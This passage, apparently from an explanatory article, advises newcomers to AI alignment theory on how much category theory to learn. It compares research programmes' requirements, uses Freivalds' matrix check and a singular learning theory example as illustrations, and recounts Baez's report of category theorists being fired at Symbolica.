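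The four parts come to about a hundred pages, which might take a mathematics graduate a hundred hours, including the exercises. They leave out Part VII, where Mac Lane introduces monoidal categories, so someone who reads only these parts won't learn the basis of string diagrams. Most of the rest of the list is about learning and decisions. It includes six research papers on the theory of reinforcement learning and large parts of a textbook on bandits, problems where an agent has to find out by trial which option gives the most reward.

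Newcomers don't need to master everything on the list before they start. Kosoy says she hasn't read every entry cover to cover and that some may not be the best sources. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, Kosoy (2025) requires a strong background in mathematics and experience proving nontrivial original theorems. Familiarity with the fields on the list earns only "bonus points". A probability theorist with a published theorem would therefore be a stronger candidate than a student who had finished Mac Lane but never proved anything new.

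Kosoy also gave nine example projects. Two of them, on string machines and on generalised string diagrams for credal sets, clearly use category theory, and a third, on compositional control theory, might. The others covered topics such as metacognitive agents and the learnability of decision rules. The programme would have taken only two to four people, and it didn't run that year for lack of funding.

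### Is category theory spreading?

In the thread *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, Moby-Dick (2026) asked a forum of category theorists who was applying category theory to alignment. Baez replied that most people who work on both are involved in Safeguarded AI. Jonty Male added that people in agent foundations are increasingly using tools from applied category theory, and gave natural latents and infra-Bayesianism as examples.

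Kosoy's proposed projects for infra-Bayesianism partly support this, since they show that she sees a use for string diagrams in the theory. A related theory project at Oxford also uses category theory to study imprecise probability, which gives upper and lower bounds on the chance of unsafe behaviour. But a proposed project isn't a result, and nobody seems to have counted papers over several years, which would be needed to show growth.

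There is weaker evidence that work on natural latents needs more category theory. John Wentworth and David Lorell show interest in the subject when they ask why engineers draw boxes and wires, but their definition of natural latents and their main results still rest on conditional independence.

### Programmes that ask for other mathematics

Some alignment theorists use ideas from complexity theory to check the work of AI systems more powerful than the checker. A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s shows how this can work. Suppose an AI multiplies two matrices, *A* and *B*, each a table of numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the answer *C*. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way would take a billion multiplications.

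The checker instead picks a random column *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones, and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This takes about three million steps. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, because any wrong entry in *C* is multiplied by some entry of *r*. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in that row, so at most one of the two values can hide the mistake. A wrong answer passes 20 independent checks with probability below one in a million, and those checks take about 6% of the original work.

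Oversight researchers want similar checks for much less tidy tasks. They need to know probability, algorithms and proofs in which a checker questions an untrusted prover. MATS, a research fellowship for newcomers to AI safety, had a group working on this in autumn 2026. The group aimed to find new definitions and constructions, and often tested its theorems with experiments on AI models.

Newcomers to singular learning theory also need little category theory at the start. Suppose a model has a single parameter *w*, and its error is *w*² in one design and *w*⁴ in another. To keep the error below 0.0001, *w* must be between −0.01 and 0.01 in the first design, but only between −0.1 and 0.1 in the second. The range of good settings is ten times as wide in the second design, so a Bayesian who starts with no preference between settings will tend to favour that design. Large networks have complicated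 regions of good settings, and singular learning theorists use geometry to measure them.

Another MATS group works on singular learning theory. It doesn't expect applicants to have deep expertise in the theory, though some familiarity helps. Applicants for theoretical work should have research experience in a field such as mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. The group also wants people willing to run experiments.

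### What the calls ask for

MATS wants theory fellows to be fluent in formal reasoning, such as proofs, probability, type theory and dynamical systems. The eight groups in its autumn 2026 theory track cover subjects from agent foundations to AI welfare, and none mentions category theory. MATS's *George Robinson* describes a group that works on explanations of mathematical statements. The group's essential requirements are mathematical maturity and good communication, and a background in the theory of machine learning is optional.

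The table also includes Kosoy's call, ARIA's call for theory teams, and the three alignment theory courses from Toronto, Pennsylvania and the Moonshot Alignment Program. Type theory, proof theory and lambda calculus count as logic, and calibrated prediction counts as learning theory. For Kosoy, the table counts the subjects on her reading list, and for ARIA, the kinds of expertise the agency brought together.

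| Call or course | Category theory | Probability | Learning theory | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS theory track | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| MATS, singular learning theory | No | No | Yes | No |
| MATS, George Robinson | No | No | Yes | No |
| Kosoy's mentorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARIA theory teams | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Toronto course | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pennsylvania course | No | No | Yes | No |
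| Moonshot track | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total out of 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Category theory comes last, but the table covers only eight calls, and they aren't a random sample. It leaves out some important recruiters, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and Iliad, which supports mathematical work on alignment. It also leaves out Iliad's six-week residency with PIBBSS, announced in PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026*. Two of the eight calls are no longer open, because Kosoy's programme didn't run and ARIA has chosen its theory teams.

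Counting calls also ignores their size. ARIA's single call led to 22 projects, while a MATS group may take only a few fellows. Category theory would do much better if we counted funding instead. But much of that money went to people who already had years of experience in the subject, so it doesn't show that a newcomer could have earned a place by studying for a few months.

The calls overlap more on general ability than on any of the four subjects. The Alignment Research Center, which tries to explain how neural networks behave, wants a strong mathematical background. Abram Demski, who leads the MATS group on trust between humans and AI, says an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. Taken literally, this favours working on the weaker of the two. Someone who scores 8 for mathematics and 2 for philosophy would raise the product from 16 to 18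 by gaining a point in mathematics, but to 24 by gaining one in philosophy. For many mathematicians, a month on the philosophy of agency would therefore help an application to this group more than a month of category theory.

### Hired and fired at Symbolica

People who specialise in category theory may depend on a few employers, which leaves them vulnerable if one dismisses staff. In February 2025, Baez described such dismissals at the AI company Symbolica. George Morgan had left Tesla to start the company with $2 million from the investor Vinod Khosla. He began with an approach to symbolic reasoning based on hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points.

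Khosla provided the further $30 million after Bruno Gavranović, Paul Lessard and others wrote their paper on category theory and network design. Morgan then hired category theorists, including Dominic Verity and Neil Ghani, at Gavranović and Lessard's suggestion.

But Morgan still wanted to pursue hypergraphs, and the disagreements continued. Baez writes that Morgan fired some of the theorists and had one of them removed from his office, and that another theorist resigned. Baez concludes that after your idea has helped someone raise a lot of money, they may be able to fire you.

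This is only Baez's account, and the people who left no longer discuss it publicly because of nondisclosure agreements. Companies in many fields hire specialists and then change direction, so one case is weak evidence of how often this happens to category theorists. A more general risk is that a specialist may have few other places to work. Ghani was later at Glaive, whose Safeguarded AI project has since closed. Baez also lists jobs at companies that work on data integration, quantum technology and Bayesian inference, but these are not mainly alignment jobs.

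Category theorists can reduce this risk because their mathematics is useful in several fields. Baez's work on combining models, which his team applies to epidemics, helped inspire the framework at the centre of Safeguarded AI. Someone who also knows probability or can build software has even more options. A newcomer without a job lined up should probably learn one of these before specialising in category theory.

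### Five starting points

A person's background often matters more than the programme they hope to join. A graduate in programming languages has already used functors and types, so they will get more out of a hundred hours of category theory than most people would. They are also well placed to work on verification but may know too little probability to judge a certificate like the one for the battery.

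A pure mathematician who already knows category theory would find another advanced course in it comfortable but would probably gain little. They need to study learning agents, uncertainty and computation, and their background can help them learn some of this faster. For example, Markov categories would introduce them to probability in a familiar language, although they would still have to practise with actual numbers.

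The hours in the table are rough estimates, and cover only category theory.

| Background | What to learn | How far to go in category theory | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience of proofs | Proofs, through a first course in logic or linear algebra, plus the basic definitions of category theory | About 5 hours for now | Theory mentors want people who can write proofs, and the definitions mean more to someone who has examples |
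| Machine-learning engineer | String diagrams for causal models | About 10 hours, or 30 for interpretability research | They help with papers on causal abstraction, while existing software already computes gradients |
| Programming-languages graduate | Monads, adjunctions and lenses, then Markov categories, alongside a full course in probability | About 100 hours | Functors and types are already familiar, and verification of uncertain systems also needs probability |
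| Pure mathematician who already knows category theory | Probability, learning theory and complexity theory | 10 to 20 hours on Markov categories, and no more general theory | The main gap is knowledge of the systems that the categories would describe |
| Person joining a categorical project | The structures in the project's own papers, such as double categories or lenses | Research competence for a theorist, or a few hours for a software engineer | The work already calls for it, and colleagues can say which parts matter |
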